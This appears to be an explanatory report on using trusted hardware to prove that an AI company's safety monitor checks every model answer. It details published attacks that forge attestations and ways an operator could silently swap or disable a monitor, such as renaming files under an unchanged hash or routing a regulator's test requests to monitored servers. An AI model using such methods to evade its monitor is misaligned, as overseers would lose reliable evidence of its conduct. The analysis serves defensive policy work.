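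The positive answers also assume that the trusted hardware works and that an auditor has checked the monitor's code. The company in the example has plaintext weights, so it can't yet prove that the monitor screens all of the model's answers. The regulator could accept a narrower promise that every customer who wants proof of monitoring can get it. It could also require licensees to run only encrypted copies. For the company's other customers and its own staff, the regulator would still have to rely on inspections and on penalties for unmonitored service.

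## Can an operator who holds the machine defeat the hardware?

All the evidence that trusted hardware gives the regulator depends on nobody extracting the chip's secrets. A company that owns its 1,000 servers can physically open any of them, and the chip makers don't promise to protect a running machine against its owner.

Researchers announced in October 2025 that they had extracted keys from protected servers. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). NVIDIA regards the memory inside its GPU packages as safe from common physical tools, but its confidential mode relies on an Intel or AMD virtual machine and so has the same weakness.

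The vendors cover some physical attacks. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them later. The encryption doesn't protect against someone who tampers with the machine while it runs.

People disagree about whether vendors should exclude physical attacks from the threats their hardware is meant to withstand. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that these products ought to withstand an attacker with physical access. Asad and colleagues answer that the attacks confirm the vendors were right to exclude them. The vendors' position seems defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud host, because the host guards the building and has little to gain from attacking the bank. But the exclusion removes the protection the regulator most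 needs, because the operator it must guard against holds the machine.

### What server chips gave up

Intel's early SGX enclaves ran on desktop and laptop processors and protected little memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that the move to servers raised the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A monitor needs the higher limit because its classifier alone can fill several gigabytes. The chip makers dropped two protections to encrypt that much memory at an acceptable speed.

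The old memory encryption design mixed in a value that changed with every write, so if a monitor wrote the verdict "safe" to the same address twice, the two encrypted copies looked different. Server chips use only the key and the address, so the same verdict at the same address produces the same encrypted copy every time. An observer can't decrypt it but can tell when a value recurs, and researchers have used that kind of leak to steal keys.

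The second was freshness, the assurance that memory returns the latest value. Without it, someone who controls the memory can replace the current data with an older encrypted copy, and the processor will accept it.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is a partial fix. It keeps a 28-bit check value for each small block of memory, which the processor verifies whenever it reads the block (Intel, 2026). A randomly altered block would pass about once in 268 million (2²⁸) attempts. But the check value covers the data and its address, and Intel lists no counter among its inputs, so an old block returned with its old check value would apparently still pass. Repeated values also still look alike in encrypted form. The check values take up space that servers otherwise use to correct memory errors.

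A complete fix requires new chips. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel dropped the stronger client design partly because of its performance, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

### The published breaks

The WireTap attack, from September 2025, extracted a key that signs SGX attestations. It required physical access to an Intel server and less than $1,000 of equipment.

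Battering RAM, published at the same time, also needed physical access. Intel says it let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. According to a press report quoted in *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security*, it also defeated AMD SEV-SNP and could plant software backdoors. An operator with this ability could change a monitor after launch without changing its measurement.

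TEE.fail followed in October and worked on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access, control of the host's operating system and under $1,000 of second-hand equipment; earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies attestations from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work on an unprotected machine. On AMD's newest chips, they took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

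Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of an AMD EPYC Milan processor using only software, without physical access. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which any company can do on its own servers. With the root secret, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any firmware version.

| Attack | Processors affected | Vendor's response |
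|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD SEV-SNP servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope, but integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips helps against this type of attack |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 | Out of scope, with no fix planned |
| Shen and Qin's attack | AMD EPYC Milan | AMD's expert believed no action was necessary |

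Together, these results mean the regulator cannot assume that any current Intel or AMD server chip will resist an attack by its owner. Chuang and colleagues say their attack alone affects nearly all server TEEs on the market. Intel has told them that no microcode update can change the memory encryption, so the weakness will remain for the life of the chips.

AMD justified its reply to Shen and Qin by saying that the theft of the root secret depends on another flaw, which they had reported in January 2026 and which builds on one AMD had disclosed in 2021. That is a fair account of how the attack works, but it doesn't help a regulator who receives a forged report. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so refusing Milan chips is an easy precaution.

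### Why a leaked key is worse than a leaked prompt

If the company gets hold of a chip's attestation key, the regulator can no longer check anything that chip reports. This is more serious than someone reading a prompt out of protected memory, which takes away some of one customer's privacy.

Suppose the company extracts the key from one of its servers and switches off that server's monitor. When the regulator sends a fresh random number, the company writes a report containing that number, the approved register values and the unmonitored server's public key. It signs the report with the extracted key, and the report passes all the regulator's checks. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report full of nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer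 at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

A stolen key also works on other machines. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that each Intel platform has its own key, so a leak compromises only one processor's identity. But a verifier can't tell whether a particular report was signed with a stolen key. The company could extract the key from one chip and use it on ten hidden servers, whose reports would all appear to come from that chip.

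The regulator can limit this by counting chips. If it demands 1,000 different chip identities for 1,000 servers, one stolen key can stand in for only one of them at a time, so the company would have to break a chip for each unmonitored server. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes per machine. At that rate, ten servers would take two and a half hours and all 1,000 would take 250 hours, plus the time needed to fit and remove the equipment. The work would be tedious, but an AI company could easily manage it.

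A monitor can fail even if the attestation key stays secret. On AMD hardware, TEE.fail extracted a program's key rather than the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. A monitor that signs its verdicts keeps the same kind of key in memory. If the company copied that key, it could sign "safe" verdicts for answers that no classifier had examined and log them in the proper order.

Encrypted weights are also at risk. A broker that releases a model's decryption key to any server with a valid attestation would also release it to a server with a forged one, and fixing the flaw later would not recover the weights. Such a loss can spread beyond one machine. Participants in Secret, a blockchain network, share one master key inside their enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues obtained that master key by extracting a key from a single participant's machine.

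### Updates and revocation

Chip makers can repair most software flaws. Shen and Qin list several recent attacks on SEV-SNP that AMD addressed with new firmware or microcode, each with a higher version number. The regulator can then refuse reports from older versions.

AMD built its signing keys to make that refusal effective. Each firmware version receives a secret derived from the chip's root secret by repeated hashing. Leaving out a final step, the secrets for versions 0 to 255 follow one rule:

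s₂₅₅ = root secret

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 20 receives the secret s₂₀. Someone who breaks that firmware and steals s₂₀ can hash it to get s₁₉ and imitate older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get s₂₁. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 21 and the regulator requires that version, the stolen secret is useless.

Shen and Qin's attack defeats this scheme because it extracts the value at the top, s₂₅₅. Anyone who has it can compute the secret for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released. The root secret sits in fuses set at manufacture, so an update doesn't replace it, and the regulator has to stop accepting the chip.

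A vendor can revoke a stolen key by listing it as no longer valid, but only if someone tells it about the theft. A cloud host that found a tampered server would have reason to do so, but a company that had tampered with its own server would not, and the company's forged reports would look normal. Unless a whistleblower or an inspector exposed the tampering, the vendor would not know to revoke the key.

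Even then, the vendor may take time to act. Sakurai's system lets the owner of a machine withdraw its own endorsement of the machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. If the owner is the suspect, the regulator should keep the list of withdrawn endorsements and decide how far back to distrust the machine. Tree heads that an outside witness signed before the theft still show whether anyone has since rewritten the records they cover, but it may be hard to establish when the theft took place.

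Intel machines also allow a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identity, and the old identity's endorsements no longer apply. This helps an honest owner recover from an intruder, but a dishonest owner could reset the machine for the inspector and compromise it again the next day.

### Proving where a machine stands

A company that rents its servers can't open them, but it can buy a similar server, extract the key in its own office and use that key to answer the regulator. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the chip's location. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer says he could run it in his basement and produce an Intel attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

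The missing evidence is a statement about who has custody of the chip, and several projects now try to supply it.

Rezabek and colleagues combine a report from the TEE, which traces back to Intel, with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that the cloud provider certifies. Matching measurements in both reports tie the virtual machine to the provider's hardware. They treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, assuming that a host would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

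In TEE Anchor, the organisation that owns a server signs a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. If the company answers with a key stolen from its own office server, the vendor's certificate ties that key to the office server's chip, so the identifiers don't match. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. The design needs no TPM and also covers AMD and Arm.

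Intel has its own version, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, signed by the owner or fleet manager, not Intel. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke one. If a cloud host sold a server after two years, the statement might remain valid for another three years while the buyer held the machine. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. The system is still new. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel, an Intel forum moderator, announces the first version of the tool that extracts the machine identities.

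Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from the paper of that name, check machines in person rather than relying on the owner's word, and record each chip's identity and location in a shared register. When the Ritual engineer reviewed the alliance in 2026, only this first level, the in-person checks, was working. The alliance had specified two more levels, one based on TPM evidence and one on continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither. Inspecting every processor in person is slow, and a visit shows only where a chip was that day.

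According to the same review, Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations carry the provider's own signature. Those from Google's standard Intel and AMD virtual machines did not, although Google was reportedly working on it. On AMD hardware, the alternative signing key hides a chip's identity, but AMD issues it to a named cloud provider, so the regulator can still learn which firm holds the machine. The host would then have to supply a count of its chips separately.

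All these schemes assume that no attacker has physical access to the hardware. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the owner's machines, and Rezabek and colleagues count the data centre among the trusted parties. If the AI company owns the data centre, its endorsement gives the regulator no new information, because it proves only that the company has the server.

### Two vendors, seals and open designs

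The regulator could require two monitors, one on Intel hardware and one on AMD, and accept only answers that both had signed. A flaw in one vendor's firmware, or a corrupt employee at one vendor, would then not be enough to get a false answer accepted. Each monitor should have its own signing key. The Ritual engineer observes that running the same check on several machines strengthens integrity, because one honest machine can expose a false result, but that storing the same secret on all of them weakens confidentiality, because any one of them can leak it.

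Using a second vendor's hardware adds less protection when the company owns the servers and has physical access to them. TEE.fail works on both Intel and AMD, and the equipment is cheap, so the company would only have to carry out the attack twice. It would also have to pay for screening every answer twice. This defence better suits a company that rents its servers.

Tamper-evident seals are designed to show whether someone has opened a server. An inspector could check the server's memory and circuit boards, close the case with a numbered seal and return unannounced to see whether the seal was intact. The Proof of Cloud Alliance already lists tamper-evident radio tags among its ways of registering a machine.

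Seals would be a burden on a large fleet. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX to run, so 1,000 servers would contain at least 8,000 modules, and some will fail in any year. Each repair would break a seal and need a witness. A broken seal could also go unnoticed until the next visit, so if visits were three months apart, the company could use forged reports for most of a quarter. Shen and Qin's attack works through software, so it could extract a Milan server's root secret without anyone opening the case.

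If the monitor is a text classifier in a gateway, the inspector may only need to seal the gateways, which are a small part of the fleet. An activation probe has to run on the same GPUs as the model, so using one would mean sealing the GPU servers.

The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to fix the hardware itself. As the Ritual engineer describes it, the project plans open chips, whose design anyone can read and whose finished silicon outsiders can inspect without destroying it. Its signing chip would regenerate its key each time from tiny physical differences in the silicon instead of storing it, and an intruder's probes would tend to destroy those differences. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study. Publishing a design doesn't by itself stop an attack on memory, so an open chip would still need memory encryption with the variation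 and freshness that current server chips lack.

### Trusting the chip maker

Even if the operator behaves well, the regulator also has to trust the chip maker. For AMD, Asad and colleagues say this means trusting that the factory put no backdoor in the silicon, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that its firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that its key server gives out authentic certificates. They describe the arrangement as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

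A dishonest vendor wouldn't have to break a chip, because it could certify a key that isn't in any chip. The Ritual engineer suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they sell, which means a government could compel them to hand some over. He calls this speculative.

A national regulator checking a domestic company can be fairly confident in evidence that Intel or AMD vouches for. Either firm would risk its whole confidential-computing business by forging evidence for one customer. The same evidence would carry less weight in an agreement between rival states, because one side's government could pressure the firm that vouches for the other side's compliance.

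Vendors could reduce how much others must trust them by publishing every chip certificate they issue in an append-only log, as website certificate authorities already do. An inspector could then look for certificates that match no chip on the company's premises. Requiring evidence from two vendors in different countries would also help, since it would be harder for a single government to corrupt both.

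### When the company runs the data centre

| Defence | If the company rents its servers | If the company owns the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates | Stop known software attacks | Stop known software attacks, but not physical ones |
| Revocation | Works once the host or vendor learns of a theft | Works only if an inspector or whistleblower finds the theft |
| Endorsement by the machines' owner | Strong, if the host is honest | Worthless, because the company endorses itself |
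| Two vendors' hardware | Protects against a flaw or corruption at one vendor | Also makes the company break two kinds of chip |
| Seals and surprise visits | Rarely needed | Reveal physical tampering, after a delay |
| A gateway in another firm's building | Adds a second independent host | Keeps the text monitor out of the company's reach |
| Open hardware | Not available yet | Not available yet |

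The last defence that works in both columns is the most practical for a company with its own data centre. The model stays on the company's GPUs, and every answer passes through an attested gateway on a server at an independent host, which endorses the server's location. The company can't open that server, and a key stolen from one of its own chips would carry the wrong identity. The regulator still has to make sure answers can't leave by another route. An activation probe can't move to the host unless the company also gives the host a copy of the model to run, which it may well refuse to do.

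If the monitor has to stay in the company's building, trusted hardware still makes cheating harder. Without it, one administrator can change a setting and later call it a mistake. Forging an attestation on a current chip requires someone to obtain equipment, take a server out of service, open it and extract a key, and colleagues may notice. The Ritual engineer makes this point about cloud hosts, where guards and access records add to the risk of getting caught. In the company's own building, the guards work for the company, so the regulator would need inspections, protection for whistleblowers and penalties large enough to deter the attempt.

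## What do deployed systems show, and who checks them?

Some large companies already run AI models inside trusted hardware to convince users that the operator can't read their data. The regulator, by contrast, wants evidence that a monitor judged every answer. Both aims require many of the same components, so these services show how well those components work in practice.

WhatsApp's Private Processing is especially useful to the regulator because some of its content checks run inside the TEE and two outside security firms have published reviews of it.

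### How WhatsApp's system works

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Phones often can't run the large language models needed to summarise those messages, so Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced an optional service that does the work in a TEE on Meta's servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company has since updated twice, describes what happens when a user asks for a summary:

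1. The app obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it is a genuine WhatsApp client without revealing whose it is.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which removes the user's network address.
3. Meta's routing software picks a server without knowing who the user is.
4. A program in that server's confidential virtual machine creates a new key pair and returns an attestation that covers the public key and a random number from the app.
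5. The app checks the attestation, and sends the messages only if every check passes.
6. An orchestrator program in the virtual machine passes the request to language models on other protected servers, after checking their attestations too.

The AMD launch measurement covers the software that starts first, and each layer then checks the next, up to the container that holds the application. Models and prompts load separately, so for each one the attestation also carries a signed statement that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged its hash. On a server with a GPU, the virtual machine checks NVIDIA's report and shuts down if the check fails.

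Meta promises to release its programs, its list of withdrawn versions and the identities of its servers to eligible researchers. It keeps the language models and their standing instructions private, and according to Trail of Bits, only contracted reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can examine them. Cloudflare maintains and signs the log as a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so readers have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

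### A content check with a hidden verdict

Because Meta can't read the messages, any check on their content has to run on the user's phone or inside the TEE. In its 2025 review, Trail of Bits described an "Output Guard", a second language model on separate protected servers that checked the quality of the first model's output. The firm listed bypassing "AI guardrails" among the possible attacks on these models, so the checks probably covered safety as well. NCC Group reviewed the guard's prompt templates.

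Meta's current list of logged items includes the thresholds for its "integrity checks" and a database that those checks use. If the company in the example logged its thresholds too, it would have to create a new log entry to raise its blocking threshold.

Meta keeps its classifiers' verdicts secret from itself. It even hides the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and the classifiers, because an observer could infer a verdict from it. This protects users whose messages the classifiers flag, but it leaves a regulator with no evidence of what the classifiers decided.

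Users can turn on reports that record their requests, the responses, the servers' attestations and the hashes of the integrity models. A user could use such a report to show an auditor which classifier a server had loaded, but not that the classifier had judged the response, because the report's main fields don't include a verdict.

| | What WhatsApp's system provides | What the regulator would also need |
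|---|---|---|
| Software | Logged hashes of programs, models and thresholds | Source code, and tests of the classifier |
| Client's check | The user's app checks each new connection | Evidence about customers who don't want to check |
| Verdict | Hidden from Meta | Proof that the monitor judged the answer and that its verdict took effect |
| Record | The servers keep no messages or answers | A log that lasts for months |
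| Coverage | Requests that use this optional service | Every response the company sends |

Signed counters could close part of this gap without exposing anyone's messages. Meta lets numerical counters leave the TEE and considers them safe because they contain no user data. The company in the example could have its attested gateway count the answers it releases and the verdicts it obtains, and sign both totals. If the totals were a million answers and 990,000 verdicts, the regulator would know that 10,000 answers had been released without screening. The totals would not reveal an unmonitored copy of the model elsewhere.

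### Apple, Google and Anthropic

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute are also in operation. According to Gloria Z, they follow the same pattern as WhatsApp's system, in which the user's software verifies the TEE before opening an encrypted channel to it, and the company publishes software logs or lets outsiders audit the code. Apple and Google both mention protected enclaves for their AI accelerators. Her account draws on the companies' own papers and blog posts, so it is better evidence of what they designed than of how well it works.

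Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but this doesn't show that it runs such a system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, considers three parties: the user who owns the data, the company that owns the model, and the service provider, typically a cloud host. The design can hide the data, the model's weights, or both from the two parties that don't own them. As in Confidential AI's system, a key service can release decryption keys only to an attested program.

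In this design, the model's owner must be able to confirm which program is using its weights. Letting the user inspect the program is optional, and without that inspection the user has to trust the owner. The regulator is in the user's position, because the company it is checking is the model's owner, so the regulator would have to require that it can inspect the program too.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to keep the weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't reach them directly. This is meant to prevent theft, but a regulator would need the same arrangement to lock a model to its monitor. They cite a report by the research organisation RAND that, for the highest security levels, requires TEEs with protection against physical attack. Current server chips don't protect against physical attacks by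 their owner.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before its launch. Six consultants spent a total of 12 person-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to deployed machines. They assumed that attackers might be Meta staff with physical access to the servers. They found 28 issues, eight of which were high severity.

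Some of the most serious flaws came from data that a server used but the hardware hadn't measured, such as the settings file mentioned earlier. The host gave each virtual machine a disk image containing settings, certificates and log proofs, and one file set environment variables for a start-up program. Trail of Bits explained that an insider could add a variable that made Linux load an extra library, and hide that library on the same disk under a name that looked like a log proof. The library would run with full privileges and could replace the main server with a copy that leaked messages, without changing the measurement.

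Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, and these must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Measured code now limits what the file can do, though the file itself is still unmeasured.

The second unmeasured input was the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. Trail of Bits made a table describing a fake device and used it to write a chosen value into the virtual machine's memory. A malicious hypervisor could do the same to steal keys or plant code. Meta replaced the start-up software with a version that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now covers that hash.

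The hypervisor could also reach the virtual machine through input and output ports that the service didn't need. The consultants showed how data sent through one of these ports could end up at a chosen address in memory. Meta's kernel now permits only a short list of ports.

In a monitored service, the operator could use routes like these to overwrite a blocking threshold after launch, and the attestation would still pass.

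Other flaws were in how WhatsApp's app checked the attestation:

| Flaw | What an insider could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation contained no random number from the app | Steal a server's key once and impersonate that server indefinitely | Each attestation now includes one |
| The app relied on the patch level that the firmware reported | Run old, vulnerable firmware that claimed to be current | The app reads the level from AMD's certificate |
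| The app accepted any genuine AMD chip | Use a key stolen from a chip that Meta had never owned | Partial: Meta logs the certificates of its own chips |
| Log entries never expired | Bring back an old version with a known weakness | Virtual machine images expire after three weeks |

The third flaw took little skill to exploit because keys from compromised AMD chips were already available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. Outsiders can now check the log for such keys, but they can't confirm that the chips listed there are intact or in Meta's buildings.

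### The flaws that matter most for a monitor

Three of the findings are more serious for a monitor than for a service that summarises messages.

The software that checked log proofs didn't check which kind of server each proof belonged to. The orchestrator could therefore try to reach the Output Guard but connect to a summarising server instead, and every signature would still be valid. An operator could use this flaw to replace a monitor with a program that never blocks anything. Meta's first fix limited connections to a set of trusted server types but, as Trail of Bits pointed out, didn't make the software check that each server was the right type. Meta's later white paper describes separate rules for each service, which should fix the flaw if Meta applies them to every connection.

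Another program checked the log proofs for models and prompts. When Trail of Bits altered one of the files as a test, this program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta has since changed the service so that it doesn't start if the check fails. An honest developer can easily make this mistake, so an auditor should read a monitor's code and also test it by breaking each part in turn. Trail of Bits believes such tests would have caught many of the 28 issues.

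Meta has not fixed the third flaw. For a folder of private files, it hashes the contents in alphabetical order of the file names but leaves out the names themselves. Suppose a monitor used this scheme, and an auditor approved a folder with two files:

- `monitor.txt`, which contains strict rules;
- `notes.txt`, which contains lenient rules that the monitor never reads.

The operator renames the first file to `archive.txt` and the second to `monitor.txt`. The contents are still in the same order, so the hash doesn't change, but the monitor now follows the lenient rules.

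Trail of Bits rated the flaw low severity, and Meta replied that these private files can't run any code. That answer is reasonable for a service that only has to keep messages secret, but it wouldn't satisfy a regulator checking a monitor, because a monitor's instructions can disable it without running any code. The regulator should ask for a hash that also covers the file names.

### How much the reviews establish

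Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. The eight unfixed issues were all of low or informational severity. Two high-severity issues remain partly open. One is the missing proof that each chip is in Meta's custody. The other is that outsiders can't rebuild the virtual machine's image from source code.

The second gap was that Meta's engineers compiled the start-up firmware by hand at the time of the review, which could hide a deliberate flaw. The consultants described how an engineer could change the firmware to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The engineer could then search for a malicious file whose hash began with the same four bytes as the expected hash, and nobody testing the service would notice a difference. Meta now builds its images automatically and records where each part came from, but this helps its own security team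 more than it helps a regulator who distrusts the whole company.

CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group's separate review of the system took 115 person-days and supported Meta's privacy claims, but that the reviewers warned of critical dependencies. NCC Group listed 21 vulnerabilities, bringing the total for the two reviews to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

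The two reviews are good evidence that a large company can build such a system and repair it under outside scrutiny. They're weaker evidence about a company that wants to cheat, because Meta invited the reviewers and gave them what they needed. Trail of Bits also excluded several threats from its review, including specialised physical attacks on production machines, collusion between Meta and Cloudflare, and users who trick the guard model.

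It applied the standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run for a while as long as someone is likely to discover the code. That may be enough to deter a company from spying on its users, but a regulator worried about instructions for a nerve agent may need to approve the code before it runs.

### Who would act as the verifier?

In WhatsApp's system, the user's app runs the check on every connection, but Meta writes the app. Cloudflare confirms that it has logged a hash of the software but does not review the software itself. The system therefore depends on outsiders to examine the app and the released images.

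Meta may withhold an image from outside researchers, typically for up to 90 days, when the image contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential. If images still expire after three weeks, Meta could retire one before any independent researcher had seen it. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and pay an outside reviewer to examine any image it has to withhold for longer.

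A paid auditor also has trouble keeping up with new releases. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, so about four would appear during a month-long review like Trail of Bits'. An auditor could keep up only by reviewing the changes in each version, which would require the source code.

The regulator could do part of the check itself. Gloria Z points out that an auditor verifies a server much the same way a user's app does. WhatsApp's anonymous routing would help hide which requests are the regulator's tests.

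The review showed that this anonymity could easily fail, because Meta's servers supplied the encryption keys for the app's anonymous requests and could have given one user a different key from everyone else. Any request that used that key would then have identified its sender. An operator could identify a regulator's test account in the same way and route its requests to a monitored server. Fastly now distributes the keys, so the protection depends on Fastly and Meta not colluding. The regulator could choose, or at least approve, the relay company.

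None of these verifiers can do anything unless the company offers a TEE, and the rules that Zhou and colleagues compared don't oblige it to. The gap in those rules is what the researchers call service integrity, which they define with two conditions that must hold for every request x:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) is the probability distribution of the answers the service actually gives, and M(x) is the distribution the promised model would give. D measures the difference between them, which must not exceed a small allowance ε. In the second condition, c is the amount the customer is charged, τ is the usage and π is the published price formula.

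Even a law with both conditions wouldn't protect the monitor, because a company could run the right model at the right price with its classifier switched off. The law would also have to require that an approved monitor check each answer and that the result determine whether the answer is sent.

A duty to accept audits would be useful alongside that condition but couldn't replace it. Auditors inside the company can read the source code, count the servers and interview staff, so they might discover an unmonitored copy of the model that attestation would miss. But they can't watch every answer between visits. The regulator would do best to require both. The auditors would approve the monitor's measurements and search for other copies, while attested gateways would supply signed counts of the verdicts and evidence about each connection.

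### Who wants an attested monitor?

Companies have commercial reasons to build most of the technology this protection needs. Gloria Z sees the number of AI companies already using TEEs as a sign of demand for privacy. She thinks governments are unlikely to force auditing on the industry quickly, and she would rather build on products that companies already find profitable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer can use TEEs to run its model in a cloud or on a customer's premises without handing over the weights.

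A company that sells private AI also has a reason to protect its monitor. Because the company cannot read its customers' conversations, a monitor inside the TEE may be its only way to stop people from using its servers to help build a weapon. Evidence that the monitor works could help the company respond to people who want private AI banned as unsafe.

Companies also have reasons to avoid these protections. Meta's engineers can't log in to a production virtual machine or export its operating system's logs, and Meta had to build separate tools for finding faults. Companies that update their serving software every day would find such limits irritating. An attested monitor also produces evidence that a regulator could use against the company, and switching the monitor off saves money.

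Customers who share private messages have a reason to demand attestation, because they benefit when their app checks the server. But few of them have a reason to demand proof that a classifier judged the answers, and some would object to a monitor that reported anything about them.

Customers will therefore probably pay for measured software, fresh attestations and anonymous routing. They are much less likely to pay for signed verdicts or proof that every answer passed the monitor, so a regulator that wants those will have to require them.
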